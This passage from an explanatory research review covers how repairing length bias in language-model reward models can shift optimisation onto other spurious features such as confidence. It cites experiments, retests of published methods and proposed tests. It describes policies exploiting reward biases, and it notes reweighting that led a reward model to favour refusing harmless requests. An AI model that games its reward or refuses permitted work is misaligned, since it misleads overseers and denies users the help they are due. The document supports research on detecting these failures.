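| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
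|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This standard is demanding, because a repair that makes answers better but slightly more formal would count as contaminated. Changes in either direction count, so a repair that reduced overconfidence as well as length would not be fully successful.

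### Why a fixed test set can't separate them

Suppose the true reward is correctness, and the learned reward adds two spurious features:

learned reward = length + confidence + correctness

Each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The repair removes length, leaving confidence + correctness. If the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses and the KL penalty has strength β = 1, removing length changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length. The table shows four starting policies:

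| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Now suppose a developer tests both rewards on a fixed set of responses in which the three features are uncorrelated. Ranking accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, whichever starting policy the developer plans to use. Any other score computed from these responses would also be the same in all four cases, even if the developer knew the true reward of every response. This is the idea behind the impossibility proof by Lamparth and colleagues: the test data and both rewards stay fixed, and only the starting policy varies. (Their example uses a positive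 correlation between length and confidence, so confidence actually falls in their case of "substitution".)

The example also shows that the idea of optimisation pressure moving elsewhere is partly a metaphor. When length is uncorrelated with the other features, removing the bias towards length leaves them unchanged. If the developer instead trains to the same KL divergence as before, and all three features are uncorrelated in the starting policy, confidence rises by 22%, but so does the true reward.

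Despite the theorem, test accuracy can be a useful guide, though it can't guarantee that a particular repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

The proof also requires that the test responses not come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward, to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This estimate is poor when optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare at the start. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, type C made up 1% of responses before optimisation and 49% afterwards with β = 0.5. A sample of 100 responses from the starting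 policy would contain no type C responses 37% of the time.

### What would be enough

A developer can, however, identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every spurious feature in the responses of both optimised policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The result is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It doesn't help developers find the spurious features or obtain the true reward.

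### A length penalty that hurt accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with reinforcement learning. The policy received

R = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where r is the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, for 600 steps. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without giving options. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct.

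| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often but slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for the true reward. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answers when a user objected, did not change significantly.

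The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it moved the problem to another bias. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident answers among those the policy was writing. That test would show whether optimisation had pushed confidence up. The penalty could have caused most of the result by directly reducing the policy's ability.

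The strongest penalty, λ = 8, also overcorrected the length bias. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though a cap of 256 tokens may have limited their growth. With λ = 8, answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The weaker penalty kept answers near their original length, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy with that penalty could be due to chance. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can backfire but not how often a well-calibrated one does.

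### Two published repairs on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two ways of removing length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts that curve from the scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it.

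Each reward model chose the best of 64 responses from a 1-billion-parameter language model. Across the responses to all prompts together, the calibration by Huang and colleagues cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows the correlation within prompts, followed by how often a judge preferred the repaired model's choice to the original model's, adjusted for length:

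| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
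| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration reversed the length bias of three of the five models, so that they scored shorter answers higher instead of longer ones. It significantly lowered the win rate for two models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it cut the accuracy of the RewardBench 2 model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed accuracy for the other four models by less than a percentage point. Removing the direction improved the win rate for four of the five models.

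These results show that a repair can look successful in pooled data and fail within prompts. The researchers measured no spurious feature other than length, so the results don't show that another bias replaced it. The correlation within prompts also predicted the win rate poorly. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest preference for short answers, but its choices still improved.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* had reported consistent improvements in length-controlled win rates with four combinations of language model and reward model. Its language models were trained with DPO, whereas the retest used best-of-64, so both sets of results could be right. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the method that did better in the retest.

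### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish a successful repair by their definition:

- In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, as estimated by a judge or benchmark. For two of these, the evidence comes from the retest above.
- Twelve reported a better optimised policy but didn't measure a full set of other features.
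- Thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on the quality of an optimised policy.

This finding concerns missing measurements and is not evidence that 30 methods failed. The twelve include RRM and Crome. For RRM, the only feature measured in the optimised policy was length, which is one of the features RRM is meant to correct. Crome's tests also covered refusals. With best-of-N, the responses Crome selected refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those the ordinary reward model selected. After DPO training, the policy that used Crome had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the one that used the ordinary reward model, so a small increase in refusals may be acceptable.

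Some methods change the training data instead of the finished reward. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary policy 57% of the time on one dataset but only 44% on another. Without measurements of other features, nobody can tell whether the 44% result came from overcorrecting for length or from another bias replacing it.

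Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted existing preference pairs to reduce a reward model's biases. The model's accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on an easy set of safety comparisons, because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The model seems to have started favouring short refusals of harmless requests. Wang et al. didn't train a policy, so it isn't clear whether one would have learned to refuse more.

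### How far the argument applies to augmentation

The formal theory describes subtracting a feature from a finished reward, whereas augmentation trains a new reward model. Lamparth and colleagues discuss changes to the data for DPO. They prove that their positive result still applies, but they expect the impossibility result to hold without proving it. The same example still covers at least some cases of augmentation. If retraining on added pairs turned length + confidence + correctness into confidence + correctness, the four starting policies would lead to the same four outcomes.

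Retraining can also move a bias in a way that subtraction can't. Subtracting length leaves the weight on confidence alone, but a retrained model may use confidence to explain labels that it used to explain with length. Suppose a reward model can see only length and confidence, and the preferred response in 800 pairs is:

- longer and more confident in 540
- longer but less confident in 100
- shorter but more confident in 100
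- shorter and less confident in 60

A developer then adds 800 ties:

| Ties added | Bonus for being longer | Bonus for being more confident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 800 that differ only in length | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 800 that differ in both, independently | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Adding tied pairs that differ only in length reduces the bonus for length but increases the bonus for confidence, which would approach 1.39 if the developer kept adding such pairs. Adding tied pairs that differ in both features reduces both bonuses. A fixed test set could reveal a shift from length to confidence if it included pairs that differed only in confidence.

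The argument applies most directly to methods that edit known biases, such as that of Bharadwaj and colleagues. They tested their repaired reward models on rewritten pairs and on RewardBench, both fixed sets of responses. Reducing the preference for jargon on those pairs doesn't establish what a policy would do instead of using jargon. Training against several biases at once leaves a policy fewer biases to exploit, but it can still exploit features that the training didn't target.

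Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) add counterfactual pairs to correct length bias. Lamparth and colleagues report that this method raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 19% to 37% while shortening its answers, which is good evidence of a better policy. But one of the tests of the reward model used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, so a model that penalised length too heavily would have passed.

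RRM, Crome and tie training should be less likely to move the problem to another feature, because they don't target one named feature. If the added ties vary every spurious feature, the weights on all of them can shrink together, as in the last row of the table. But this depends on what varies in the ties. RRM's ties compare off-topic responses, so what the reward model learns from them about confidence may not fully carry over to on-topic responses. Crome's edits and ties can only vary features that the rewriting model changes or that already differ between the original responses. And if every response in a pool of ties sounds equally confident, training on them could increase the reward for confidence.

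Developers of these methods could also reasonably reject the standard. If people prefer the new policy's answers on a wide range of tasks, a small change in some spurious feature may not matter. It matters more if the developer plans to optimise harder, since a slight increase in overconfidence might then grow.

### Tests that could settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising the same starting policy against both the original and the repaired reward model, with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning. Developers should then compare the two policies' true reward, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, and measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with a starting policy from a different model family. They should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the repair, because a change in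 spread alters the effect of the KL penalty even when every ranking stays the same.

For RRM and Crome, this would mean measuring confidence and sycophancy in the policies their developers have already trained. Both methods also need a test with a second starting policy, since all their policy results come from Gemma-2-9B. Tie training needs the most new work, because its main experiments measured model accuracy on test pairs.

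If the true reward falls, developers can repeat the test with a weaker repair. For augmentation, this could mean adding fewer pairs or giving them less weight in the loss. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full repair was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature may have carried useful information.

They should also check the data used to fit the repair. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a learned reward that included the square of a spurious feature. Changing only that feature's average in the data used to fit the repair turned a loss of 0.10 in true reward into a gain of 0.14.

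Even these tests can't prove that the problem hasn't moved to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a good result covers only the features someone measured. Measuring more features, however, raises the chance of a false alarm. If a repair changes nothing and developers test each feature at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding a change in at least one of three independent features, and a 64% chance with 20. Small experiments can miss real changes and make a repair look cleaner than it is. Developers should therefore report whether they found a change and how large a change their test could have missed.
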